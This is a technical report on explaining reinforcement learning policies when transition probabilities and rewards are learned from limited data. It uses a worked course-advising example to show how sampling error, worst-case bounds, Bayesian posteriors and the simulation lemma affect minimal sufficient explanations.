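# Explaining reinforcement learning policies when transition probabilities and rewards are unknown or only partly known

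## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make an agent's choices understandable to people, such as why it recommends a particular drug dose or course of study. Many explanations justify a recommended action by how it tends to lead to good outcomes, and often express that tendency as a number. This report is about what happens to such explanations when the agent had to learn the numbers from limited experience and may have learned them wrong.

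Suppose a program that advises university students recommends a certain pair of courses to a student who is two requirements short of a degree, and adds that students who take this pair usually finish on time. "Usually" is based on twenty earlier students in the same position who took the pair. Seventeen of them finished on time, which gives an estimated frequency of 0.85. With only twenty cases, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95. The explanation doesn't show the student the count, the estimate, or the interval.

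### A small decision problem

The usual mathematical model of the adviser's task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (how far the student has got, how many terms remain), a set of actions (the pairs of courses on offer), a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that scores how desirable it is to take $a$ in $s$. Most MDPs also have a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The transition probabilities and the reward function are the model parameters.

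A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected total reward from state $s'$ onwards. Suppose the recommended pair of courses leads either to a state with value 10, from which the student completes the degree, or to a state with value 0, from which the student does not. No reward comes earlier, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With the estimated frequency of 0.85, the Q-value is 0.9 × (0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0) = 7.65. A more cautious choice of courses has a much longer record, in which 1,500 of 2,000 students finished, a frequency of 0.75. Its Q-value is 6.75, so the program recommends the pair with the shorter record.

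An agent can arrive at 7.65 in two ways. A model-based agent keeps the counts, turns them into estimated transition probabilities (a learned model) and computes Q-values from those. A model-free agent stores no such estimate. Q-learning, the textbook example, keeps only a table of Q-values and corrects an entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

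where $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Once the values of the two follow-up states have settled at 10 and 0, each of the twenty students supplies a target of 9 or 0. If the learning rate shrinks so as to average these targets, the entry ends at 17 × 9 / 20, again 7.65. But the table holds only the 7.65. An action that led with certainty to a state worth 8.5 would have left the same entry, so nobody can read a frequency of 0.85 back out of it without knowing more.

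### Where the question comes from

The course adviser is a simplified version of a real one. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) built a method for proving that an action is best in a given MDP, using the fewest possible statements about how often a policy reaches rewarded states. They tried it on course selection at the University of Waterloo. One of its explanations recommends CS343 and CS448 because they are likely to take the student to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as for any other choice.

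The 0.86 came from a transition model that Khan and colleagues had estimated from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. Their method then treated the estimate as exact. Several of the 37 computer science students who rated the explanations wanted to know how the program had arrived at its transition probabilities, which Khan and colleagues attributed to the curiosity of computer scientists. A few asked for the sample size so that they could judge the accuracy. That request seems to reflect more than professional curiosity, since anyone would need the sample size to judge how far to trust 0.86. Even 14,000 records may include few students who took a particular pair of courses from a particular position.

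Khan, Poupart and Black proposed extending the method to reinforcement learning problems whose parameters "are unknown or at best partially known" in the closing remarks of *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a short workshop paper from 2011. They did not offer a method for doing so, and the 2009 paper had not listed the extension among its plans for future work. They also acknowledged that their explanations rely on the transition and reward functions as specified and cannot justify that those functions are correct.

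Khan's doctoral thesis, *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2013), restated the question and suggested two approaches. The first was to borrow from work on robust and imprecise-parameter MDPs, which replaces each exact probability with a range or set of possible values. This could make the uncertainty part of the explanation itself. The second was to measure how sensitive the explanation is to uncertainty in the model, which leaves the explanation unchanged but tests whether it would still hold if the numbers were different.

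"Unknown or at best partially known" covers more than one situation, and what an explanation can draw on depends on where the parameters come from:

- **A designer supplies them.** A wrong number is then a design mistake. Khan and colleagues describe designers who adjust parameters over and over until the output looks right, and they meant their explanations partly as a debugging aid for such people.
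- **Someone estimates them explicitly from data.** Each probability then has a sample behind it, and an error that depends on the size of that sample. In principle an explanation can report both.
- **They are only implicit in learned values.** Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, describe the case of DQN, an agent that learned to play arcade games from screen images. Its knowledge of the game consists of the weights of a neural network that outputs Q-values, plus a buffer of recent experience. Neither contains an explicit transition probability.

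One system can fall into more than one of these categories, as the Waterloo adviser did with its hand-set rewards and estimated transitions. When the parameters are only implicit, explaining an action by its consequences requires a model from another source. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the explainer as a separate party from the agent, with a model of the environment that may be incomplete or inaccurate.

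### What an explanation can be about

Suppose the true frequency for the recommended pair of courses is 0.65, and the student is told three things. "Of every 100 students who take this pair, 65 finish on time" is about the environment, and testing it requires following students. "The program estimates that 85 in 100 finish" is about the agent's estimate, and testing it requires looking inside the program. "The program recommends this pair to everyone who is two requirements short with two terms left" is about the policy. Whether that is true doesn't depend on the courses, and one can test it by running the program on many student records and noting what it recommends.

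Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the agent has learned and uses, rather than what is true of the environment. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use the related word fidelity. They warn against after-the-fact rationalizations that sound plausible but are not based on how the agent decides, because they create unfounded trust.

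An explanation can be grounded in the agent's decision and still be false. If the true frequency of finishing the recommended pair is 0.65, its Q-value is 5.85, below the cautious pair's 6.75. The explanation "this pair, because 85% finish, against 75% for the other" is still faithful, because the program made its choice by comparing those two numbers. But the 85% figure is wrong, and a student who acts on the explanation takes the worse option.

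If an action's true frequency of success is 0.65, it will show seventeen or more successes in twenty trials only about 4% of the time. But an agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions whose records overstate their true frequency. The Waterloo adviser had 21 pairs of courses to choose from. If all 21 had a true frequency of 0.65 and twenty independent records each, the chance that at least one would show seventeen or more successes is about 61%.

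An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by describing the courses accurately but not the program's reasoning. If a human adviser knew the true figure and said "because 65% finish", the figure would be correct, but it would not explain why the program preferred this pair to one at 75%. Which failure matters more depends on who is asking. A designer looking for errors needs the 0.85 that the program actually used, since that is the number to correct, while the student needs accurate information about the courses.

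### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a perfect explanation would leave the student unsure of the outcome, because someone who knew that the true frequency was 0.65 still couldn't say whether this student would be among the 65 in every 100 or the other 35. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment that remains when its probabilities are known. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that repeatedly accelerates with the same force but reaches a slightly different speed each time. Lu and colleagues give the example of the shape of the next piece in Tetris.

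Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more experience can reduce it. Badings and colleagues illustrate it with a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass is fixed, and weighing the car more accurately would narrow the range. In the advising example, the epistemic uncertainty is about whether the frequency is 0.65 or 0.85.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are easy to confuse here because the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. A figure of 0.85 on its own expresses only the aleatoric part. It looks the same whether it was estimated from 20 cases or 14,000, although with 14,000 the 95% interval would shrink to between 0.844 and 0.856. Badings and colleagues point out that probabilities estimated from data carry statistical error, and that the best policy is usually highly sensitive to small changes in them. An agent may therefore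 recommend the wrong action, and explain it with confidence, because of a seemingly minor error in an estimated probability.

More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but a system that advises people cannot always collect it. An agent in a simulator can try an action a million times. Khan observes that a system advising people may not be able to explore at all, because people will not follow a recommendation they think is poor, and the system then gets no data on whether they were right. In such settings, epistemic uncertainty may stay large for the actions that people most want explained.

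### Where the question stands

Milani and colleagues adopt a definition of reinforcement learning in which the model is unknown, so the condition that Khan and his coauthors left for future work is the normal one in the field. The survey by Milani and colleagues covers methods that learn an approximation of the transition function and generate explanations from it. One explanation they describe has the same form as the course adviser's: this action gives an 85% probability of success, compared with 38% for the alternative. They present it without a count of the cases behind either figure. The survey does include work relevant to this gap, such as a method that finds the recorded transitions whose removal would most change a Q-value, which can help a user judge whether the data are sufficient. In their roadmap for the field, they call for better study of the properties of explanations, for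 benchmarks and for explanations specific to reinforcement learning, but they do not single out uncertainty about the parameters.

Four years later, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It places the 2009 Waterloo method in a group of only four works that explain an action by the probability of reaching certain states. Its closing list of needs includes more comparisons between methods, better metrics, more user studies (55 of the 238 papers squarely within the field had one) and dedicated interfaces, but again omits parameter uncertainty. Relevant results do exist, but they are scattered over several literatures, and many come from researchers who were not trying to answer the 2011 question.

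They also differ in what they can check. A proof covers every MDP that meets its assumptions but does not show whether a particular agent meets them. In a simulation, the researcher wrote the transition probabilities and can compare the explanation's 0.85 with the true 0.65. Hospital records do not allow this comparison because each patient received one course of treatment and nobody knows the true probabilities for the others. A researcher can therefore test whether an explanation matches the estimate, but can test the estimate itself only indirectly. Studies with people measure whether participants understand, believe or act on an explanation, but people can understand and believe a false one. Milani and colleagues similarly ask researchers to test whether explanations are accurate as well as whether people find them useful, and to do so, where possible, in environments where they can compare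 the explanations with the ground truth.

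## From a known model to an estimated one: a derivation with a worked example

Khan and colleagues assume that the numbers in the MDP are exact when they construct their proofs, which they call minimal sufficient explanations. Such a proof is short enough to repeat with estimated numbers, and the steps that then fail suggest how an explanation could account for uncertainty.

### The proof when the model is exact

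The Q-value formula given earlier looks one step ahead and relies on the values of the states that follow. The proof uses a second way of writing a policy's value, which counts visits instead. The occupancy frequency $\lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(s')$ is the expected number of times, discounted, that policy $\pi$ visits state $s'$ from the start $s_0$. It solves

$$\lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(s') = \delta(s',s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)$$

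where $\delta(s',s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other. Multiplying each frequency by the reward in that state, and adding up, gives the value of the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$$

These frequencies are standard tools. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to worst-case methods, includes among the subject's basic concepts a version that counts state-action pairs.

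The course-advising MDP has 117.4 million states, so a sum with one term per state would be useless as an explanation. Khan and colleagues therefore group states by reward. The adviser's reward has two parts, one for passing six elective courses and one for covering three subject areas, and each part has two possible values. All states that share a value of one part form a group, so the sum shrinks to four terms, each a frequency multiplied by a reward.

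One of three templates turns each term into a sentence. If the recommended action reaches a group of states at least twice as often as the next best action, the sentence gives the frequency with a note that it is higher than for any other action. If the frequency is the highest by a smaller margin, the wording is "as high as any other action". Both templates also have a version for the lowest frequency. In all other cases, the sentence gives only the frequency. The frequency can exceed 1 because a policy may return to the same states. For example, Khan and colleagues' second test problem is a program that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. According to one explanation for a caregiver, doing nothing now is likely to lead to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times".

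A true sentence of this kind need not justify anything, because an inferior action can also have the highest frequency of reaching some desirable state. Khan and colleagues therefore test whether a set of terms $E$ is enough. They count the terms in $E$ in full and assume the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, for every term left out:

$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_{\min}$$

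The set is sufficient if $V_E$ is greater than the full Q-value of every other action, because the omitted terms then could not change which action is recommended.

Including a term raises $V_E$ by $\lambda_i(r_i - r_{\min})$, which Khan and colleagues (2011) call the term's gain. To find the smallest sufficient set, the algorithm sorts the terms by gain and adds them, largest first, until $V_E$ exceeds the value of the second-best action. Most of the computation goes into the frequencies, and it can grow with the cube of the number of states. By grouping states with identical values, the program still produced an explanation in about one second for course advising and four for handwashing, on a laptop of the time.

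If a designer multiplies all rewards by a positive constant, or adds the same amount to each, the explanation stays the same. A change in the explanation therefore means that the model has changed in some other way, which helps the designer find errors.

The explanations were short in both test problems. For course advising, Khan and colleagues computed them from 182 starting states: 134 needed one term, 48 needed two, and none needed three or four. For handwashing, which has 19 possible terms, they used 382 random starting states: 142 needed two terms, 94 needed three, 119 needed four, 2 needed five, and 25 needed six.

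Explanations tended to be longer when the decision was close. In course advising, the second-best action had on average 46% of the best action's value when one term was enough, and 81% when two were necessary. These percentages varied widely within both groups, and the pattern was less regular in handwashing. An error in the probabilities can overturn a close decision most easily, so a long explanation may be a weak sign of a fragile recommendation, though Khan and colleagues did not test this.

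They could not have detected such errors using the method alone, because it takes the course model's predictions as given. Khan describes this model as using the 14,000 student records to predict a student's grade in a new course from grades in the prerequisites and the overall average. Khan also remarks in the thesis that transition functions often come from insufficient or unrepresentative data.

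### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A student chooses between two pairs of courses, A and B. Finishing the degree has a reward of 10, a light term (one with a manageable workload) has a reward of 2, and getting neither has a reward of 0. The example ends after this term, so there is no discounting.

| | Finishes degree (reward 10) | Has a light term (reward 2) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
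| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.0 + 1.0 = 9.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 7.0 + 1.2 = 8.2 |

A is best. Its degree term has the larger gain, 8.0, so the algorithm adds that term first. But 8.0 is less than B's 8.2, because the test assumes that A never leads to a light term but counts B's light term in full. Adding the second term raises $V_E$ to 9.0, which exceeds 8.2, so both terms are necessary.

The templates turn this proof into two odd sentences, that A is likely to lead to a finished degree about 0.8 times, which is as high as any other action, and that A is likely to lead to a light term about 0.5 times, which is as low as any other action. The second is in the proof because A needs some credit for light terms to stay ahead, but it sounds like a reason to choose B. A reader could not reconstruct the argument from these sentences because they mention neither the rewards nor the value of B.

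If A's frequency of finishing is 0.83 instead of 0.8, the degree term alone is worth 8.3, which exceeds 8.2, so the explanation no longer needs its second sentence. If the original 0.8 came from 16 successes among 20 students, one more success would have made it 0.85 and shortened the explanation. Two fewer successes would have made it 0.7, lowered A's value to 8.0 and reversed the recommendation.

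To see the full effect of sampling error, suppose that 16 of 20 students finished after A and 14 of 20 after B. We treat the light-term frequencies as exact to keep the example small. The 95% intervals are about 0.56 to 0.94 for A and 0.46 to 0.88 for B. These come from the exact binomial method, which gives slightly wider intervals than the method used earlier to get 0.64 to 0.95 for 17 of 20. A is worth 6.6 at the bottom of its interval, and B is worth 10.0 at the top of its own. The data are therefore compatible with a large advantage for B, so the proof fails.

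With 1,600 successes among 2,000 students for A and 1,400 among 2,000 for B, the estimates are still 0.8 and 0.7, but the intervals shrink to about 0.78 to 0.82 and 0.68 to 0.72. A is worth at least 8.8 and B at most 8.4, so the proof holds throughout both intervals. Both terms are still necessary. With the same proportions, the proof begins to hold this way at a little under 500 students per action.

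Rewards can also be uncertain, and collecting more samples does not help, because designers usually set rewards by hand. Suppose a light term is worth $w$ instead of 2. A is then worth $8 + 0.5w$ and B is worth $7 + 0.6w$, so A stays best until $w$ reaches 10, the reward for the degree. The recommendation is therefore very robust to changes in $w$, but the explanation is less so, because one sentence is enough when $w$ falls below about 1.7.

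### Three ways to include the uncertainty

**A worst-case test.** The original test already assumes the worst about the terms it leaves out. One can extend the same pessimism to the model. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all MDPs that are compatible with the data. A set of terms is then sufficient if

$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \Big( V_E^{M} - \max_{a \neq a^*} Q^{M}(s_0,a) \Big) > 0$$

where $a^*$ is the recommended action. This is the calculation that failed with 20 students per action and succeeded with 2,000.

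When $\mathcal{M}$ consists of a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability, the model is an interval MDP. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also uses this kind of model, for counterfactual explanations. The worst case is not always at the end of an interval, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In an example from Badings and colleagues, one outcome has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the only other outcome has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, so the first probability cannot fall below 0.6.

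How the bounds are calculated from the data matters a great deal. Badings and colleagues describe intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which hold for any true frequency but are usually very conservative. For 20 students, the inequality gives a margin of 0.30 on either side of the estimate. For 2,000 students the margin is 0.03, and A's worst case of 8.7 is still slightly above B's best case of 8.5. A guarantee that covers several actions at once also requires wider intervals for each. For 21 pairs of courses, a joint 95% guarantee requires roughly two and a half times as many students per pair as separate 95% intervals of the same width.

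Separate intervals can also make the test too pessimistic. Suppose that A and B end in the same final project, and that everyone on A who passes it finishes, compared with 87.5% of those on B who pass it. A pass rate of 0.8 then gives the original values of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. If only the pass rate is uncertain, between 0.56 and 0.94, A is ahead at every value in the range. A test that gave A the lowest pass rate and B the highest would not show this. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) instead estimate the shared quantities and derive the transition probabilities from them. Their uncertainty estimates were substantially tighter than those from separate intervals. The Waterloo model also has a shared quantity, since one grade prediction is used in the transition probabilities of many states.

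A worst-case explanation gives the reader a strong guarantee when one exists, but often no explanation is available. With 20 students per action, the test yields no proof, and its result doesn't distinguish a recommendation that is probably right from a coin toss.

An agent can also choose its action by the worst case, and the usual robust policy does this by maximising the value it can guarantee. With the small samples, A guarantees 6.6 and B guarantees 5.8, so the robust policy picks A even though nobody can prove that A is better. A faithful explanation would then have to give A's better worst case as the reason, rather than a higher expected value. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that treating the environment as an adversary is often too conservative, using the example of a drone in uncertain wind. When policies have equally good worst cases, it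 proposes choosing one that also does well when the environment is not hostile.

**A posterior probability.** A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution over the unknown frequencies, the prior, and updates it with the data. If every frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, the updated distributions are Beta(17, 5) for A and Beta(15, 7) for B, with means of 0.77 and 0.68. A is the better action whenever its frequency of finishing exceeds B's by more than 0.02, since B gains 0.2 on A through its light terms. The probability that A is better is about 0.71.

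The same calculation gives a distribution over explanations. There is a probability of about 0.41 that the degree term alone would prove A best, about 0.29 that the proof would need both terms, and about 0.29 that no proof exists because B is better. (The figures add up to 0.99 because of rounding.)

| Students who finished after A and after B | A's lowest value against B's highest | Probability that A is best |
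|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20, 14 of 20 | 6.6 against 10.0 | 0.71 |
| 160 of 200, 140 of 200 | 8.4 against 8.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,600 of 2,000, 1,400 of 2,000 | 8.8 against 8.4 | above 0.999999 |

The middle row shows how far the two methods can differ. With 200 students per action, the worst-case test still fails, even though the probability that A is best is already 0.97. Most advisers would probably consider that probability high enough for choosing courses.

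This approach requires the reader to interpret a probability about probabilities. "There is a 71% chance that A is the better choice" is easy to confuse with "71% of students finish after A", and it gives no reason for preferring A, so it has to accompany the original sentences. It also depends on the prior. If the prior for each action is equivalent to data from ten earlier students, seven of whom finished, the 0.71 drops to 0.66. Khan lists the system's confidence in a recommendation among the things that users are not told. He later suggests adding it to an explanation to win acceptance by exploiting cognitive biases, since a statement of confidence can convey "a sense of security". A figure of 0.71 might well make users feel less secure, which would be appropriate here.

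The third approach keeps the explanation and adds a **break-even value**, the point at which the recommendation would change. If only one of these values changes, A remains best as long as its frequency of finishing is above 0.72, B's is below 0.78, and a light term is worth less than 10. An adviser could say, "Choose A, unless you think fewer than 72 in 100 students like you would finish."

This seems the most useful of the three for rewards, because it doesn't require an interval or a prior for a number that someone chose by hand. A student who cares as much about a light term as about the degree can see immediately that the recommendation does not apply to them.

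However, it leaves the reader to judge whether the true value lies beyond the threshold, which is the hardest part. It also varies only one number at a time. If both frequencies of finishing are really 0.76, neither has crossed its threshold, yet B is worth 8.8 and A only 8.6. In a longer problem, changing one probability can also alter the best later decisions, so finding each threshold may require solving the MDP repeatedly. Badings and colleagues list a related open challenge for the field, which is to determine how much uncertainty one can add to a model's transition probabilities before some property of interest fails.

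### How errors grow with the horizon

The example lasts one step. In longer problems, small errors in the transition probabilities build up, so the predicted course of events moves further from the real one with each step. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, limits the resulting error in a policy's estimated value.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in any reward. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total error in any distribution over next states, adding up the absolute errors for all outcomes. Estimating 0.80 and 0.20 as 0.75 and 0.25, for example, makes $\epsilon_T$ equal to 0.1. For any policy, the true value $V$ and the value $\hat{V}$ in the estimated model then satisfy

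$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the value error due to the transition model grows with the square of this horizon, which makes transition errors more serious than reward errors. When rewards run up to $R_{\max}$ instead of 1, the second term grows in proportion to $R_{\max}$, as in the version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

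The lemma can be far too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observed that the usual proof counts a fresh error at every step, until the model has misplaced more than all of the probability there is. They tracked instead how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap after each step. At least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives every time, and this leads to

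$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

No smaller bound is possible in general, because Lobel and Parr constructed two MDPs whose values differ by exactly this amount. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it moves at each step with probability $\epsilon_T/2$ to a state with reward 0 and never returns.

The handwashing problem has a discount factor of 0.95, so its highest possible value is 20. An error of one percentage point in each transition distribution ($\epsilon_T = 0.02$) allows a value error of up to 3.8 under the original lemma and 3.2 under the tight bound. An error of 0.01 in every reward allows a value error of only 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon_T = 0.1$, the highest possible value is 100. The original lemma's bound is then 495, which is uninformative because it exceeds that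 maximum, while the tight bound is 83.

The possible value error is much smaller in short problems. Lobel and Parr also treat the undiscounted case with $H$ steps, where the original form of the bound is $\epsilon_R H + \epsilon_T H(H-1)/4$. For a three-step problem like course advising, the same one-point error allows a value error of at most 0.03 out of 3.

The lemma applies directly to minimal sufficient explanations because $V_E$ is the value of the recommended policy under a reward function that replaces the omitted rewards with their minimum. If the rewards are known, $V_E$ and the value of the best alternative can each be wrong by at most the bound, so the proof still holds whenever the gap between them is more than twice the bound. With a discount factor of 0.95 and one-point errors, the gap would have to exceed 6.4 on a scale of 20, and few close decisions could have a gap that large.

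A less demanding test is possible because the bound uses the largest error anywhere, including in states that the policy hardly ever visits. The two Bellman equations give an exact expression for the difference:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \hat{\lambda}^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)\Big[R - \hat{R} + \gamma \sum_{s'} (P - \hat{P})(s')\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

where the bracket holds the errors for state $s$ and the action that the policy takes there. Each error counts in proportion to the estimated occupancy frequency $\hat{\lambda}$ of the state where it occurs. The program has already computed these frequencies for the explanation, so it could also use them to point out which poorly sampled states matter most to a recommendation.

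Where the samples are poor depends on which policy collected the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma, in which the error depends partly on how much the evaluated policy differs from that policy. Explanations for unusual recommendations are therefore less reliable than explanations for common practice, even when both come from the same model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that progress must come from changing how a model learns, because a sharper analysis of the lemma would add little.

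### Actions chosen for what they teach

So far we have considered an agent that has finished learning and picks the action with the highest estimated value. An agent that is still learning may instead pick an action to gather information, which can raise future returns but lower immediate ones (*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

A Bayes-adaptive MDP makes this trade-off part of the decision problem. Its states, sometimes called hyper-states, combine the ordinary state with the agent's current beliefs about the unknown parameters (*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). When there are two possible outcomes, two counts can represent these beliefs. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates the construction, which it credits to Duff (2002), with a two-state problem in which each observed transition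 adds 1 to the matching count.

The probability of the next hyper-state is an average over the agent's beliefs, so the agent knows it exactly even though it does not know the real transition probability. Ordinary planning methods can then, in principle, find the best policy. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes that policy as the best course of action relative to the agent's prior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that the policy selects actions both for their reward and for what they reveal about the parameters.

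Adding one option to the course example shows the effect. Suppose the program advises three students in turn and A's frequency of 0.8 is certain. The new option, a pair of courses called C, gives a light term half the time, as A does. Either everyone who takes C finishes or only half do, and each possibility has a prior probability of one half.

For the first student, C has an expected frequency of 0.75 and a value of 8.5, against 9.0 for A. But if that student takes C and finishes, the probability that C is the kind everyone finishes rises to two thirds. Its expected frequency rises to 0.83, which makes C the better choice for the second student. If the first student doesn't finish, C must be the bad kind, and the program switches to A. Over all three students, starting with C gives an expected total of 27.375, and using A throughout gives 27. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore recommends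 C to the first student. With only two students, it would recommend A, because starting with C would give 17.75 and using A throughout would give 18.

Telling the first student "C, because you are likely to finish" would be misleading, because this student is more likely to finish with A. A truthful explanation must include that C is expected to reduce this student's reward by 0.5 and increase the next two students' combined reward by 0.875, because the result will show whether C is worth recommending. The student might reasonably refuse to take C for that reason.

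One could apply the method of Khan and colleagues to the Bayes-adaptive MDP, since its probabilities are known. The method would report that starting with C leads to about 2.44 finished degrees among the three students, compared with 2.40 for A. It would also need the light-term sentence to complete the proof. Those sentences are correct, but they don't show that C's advantage comes from information. To show this, an explanation would have to separate the value of an action's direct results from the value of being able to respond to them.

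It would also have to disclose the prior. If the prior probability that everyone finishes C were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the best first recommendation would be A. There are no data on C, so the recommendation to the first student depends entirely on this prior and on the number of students still to come.

Most algorithms approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, which Badings and colleagues call infeasible to compute exactly because of the size of the problem. A faithful explanation must then describe the approximation. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) estimates the value of information in a short-sighted way and leaves its full value to future work. It contrasts this with a method by Kearns and Singh that heads towards unfamiliar states because it assumes they are highly rewarding, and acts at random once it reaches one. An explanation would be false if it presented either the optimistic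 assumption or the random choice as an estimate of what will happen.

### Correcting the model when an expert disagrees

Explanations can also help improve the estimates. Much of Khan's thesis concerns what to do when an expert reads an explanation and rejects the recommendation. Khan treats the rejection as evidence that the model is wrong, and adjusts the transition probabilities until the expert's choice is optimal under the model.

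The method assumes that the rewards and the discount factor are correct and that the expert is right. Each correction consists of a state $s$ and the action $a^*$ that the program should have recommended there. It constrains the model so that $Q(s,a^*)$ is at least as high as the Q-value of every other action in $s$. Khan then searches for transition probabilities that maximize the smallest margin by which the Q-value of an expert's choice exceeds that of an alternative.

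This is a hard optimisation problem because a Q-value several steps ahead involves products of unknown probabilities. Khan's solution relies on no state recurring in the thesis's recommendation problems, so the states fall into levels, one for each step. If the program changes the probabilities at only one level, every Q-value is a linear function of those probabilities, and standard linear programming finds the best adjustment. The program works through the levels repeatedly. No pass can make the fit to the expert's choices worse, but the search may stop before reaching the best fit, so Khan repeats it from random starting points. For large problems, the method groups the probabilities by variable instead of by level and uses sampling to approximate the values.

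An expert's correction shows that something is wrong, but not which number to change. If an expert insists on B in the course example, A's frequency of finishing can exceed B's by no more than 0.02. Frequencies of 0.72 for A and 0.70 for B satisfy this constraint, and so do 0.80 and 0.78. Khan's optimisation for MDPs also has no term that keeps the result close to the data. In this one-step case, B's lead is largest when its frequency of finishing is 1 and A's is 0. With those values, the program would recommend B, as the expert does, but its explanation would be absurd.

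One of Khan's simulations, where the true model was available for comparison, had a similar result. On a small fault-diagnosis problem with four tests and four causes, the version that treats every state separately produced a model that satisfied the expert's constraints but was further from the true model than the starting point was. The version that kept the problem's structure, with separate distributions for each test, did better. In the thesis's work on Bayesian networks, which model a single decision, combining constraints with data gave better results on a large diagnostic problem than using either alone.

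Khan also applied the MDP method to records of real diagnostic work in manufacturing. Seven weeks of logs contained 157 sessions, which yielded 32 usable constraints. The part of the model they covered had 54 tests and 30 possible causes, and its largest component had more than 14 million states. Nobody knew the true probabilities, so Khan drew reference models at random from those that satisfied all 32 constraints. Even a small number of constraints moved the model closer to these reference models. The experiment therefore measures how well the method recovers models that agree with the experts' choices, and many different sets of transition probabilities can agree with those choices.

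## Proofs about what a trained agent reveals of its model

Minimal sufficient explanations need explicit transition probabilities, which a model-free agent does not store. But the agent learned from the consequences of its actions, so its Q-values or choices might contain enough information to recover the probabilities. Whether they do depends mostly on how many different tasks the agent has learned.

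### What one set of Q-values leaves open

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that no general method can recover, from Q-values alone, the future states those values are based on. Their theorem concerns MDPs with more than one optimal policy, and they prove it with a small example. From the start state $s_0$, the first action leads to $s_1$ and the second to $s_2$, and neither step earns a reward. In $s_1$ the first action earns 2 and the second earns 1. In $s_2$ these rewards are reversed. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting.

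Once the agent has learned the optimal values, both actions in $s_0$ have a Q-value of 2. The value of the start state is therefore 2 whether the agent goes through $s_1$ or $s_2$, so one cannot tell from it which route the agent will take. Yau and colleagues conclude that one cannot use Q-values to say how the expected future would differ if the agent chose another action. They also conclude that one cannot predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

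The theorem is worded as if it covered every MDP with several optimal policies, but one example shows only that no method works for all such MDPs. The example also assumes that the explainer doesn't know which states the actions lead to. An explainer who knows that the first action leads to $s_1$ can look up the Q-values there, see that the first action is best again, and predict a reward of 2.

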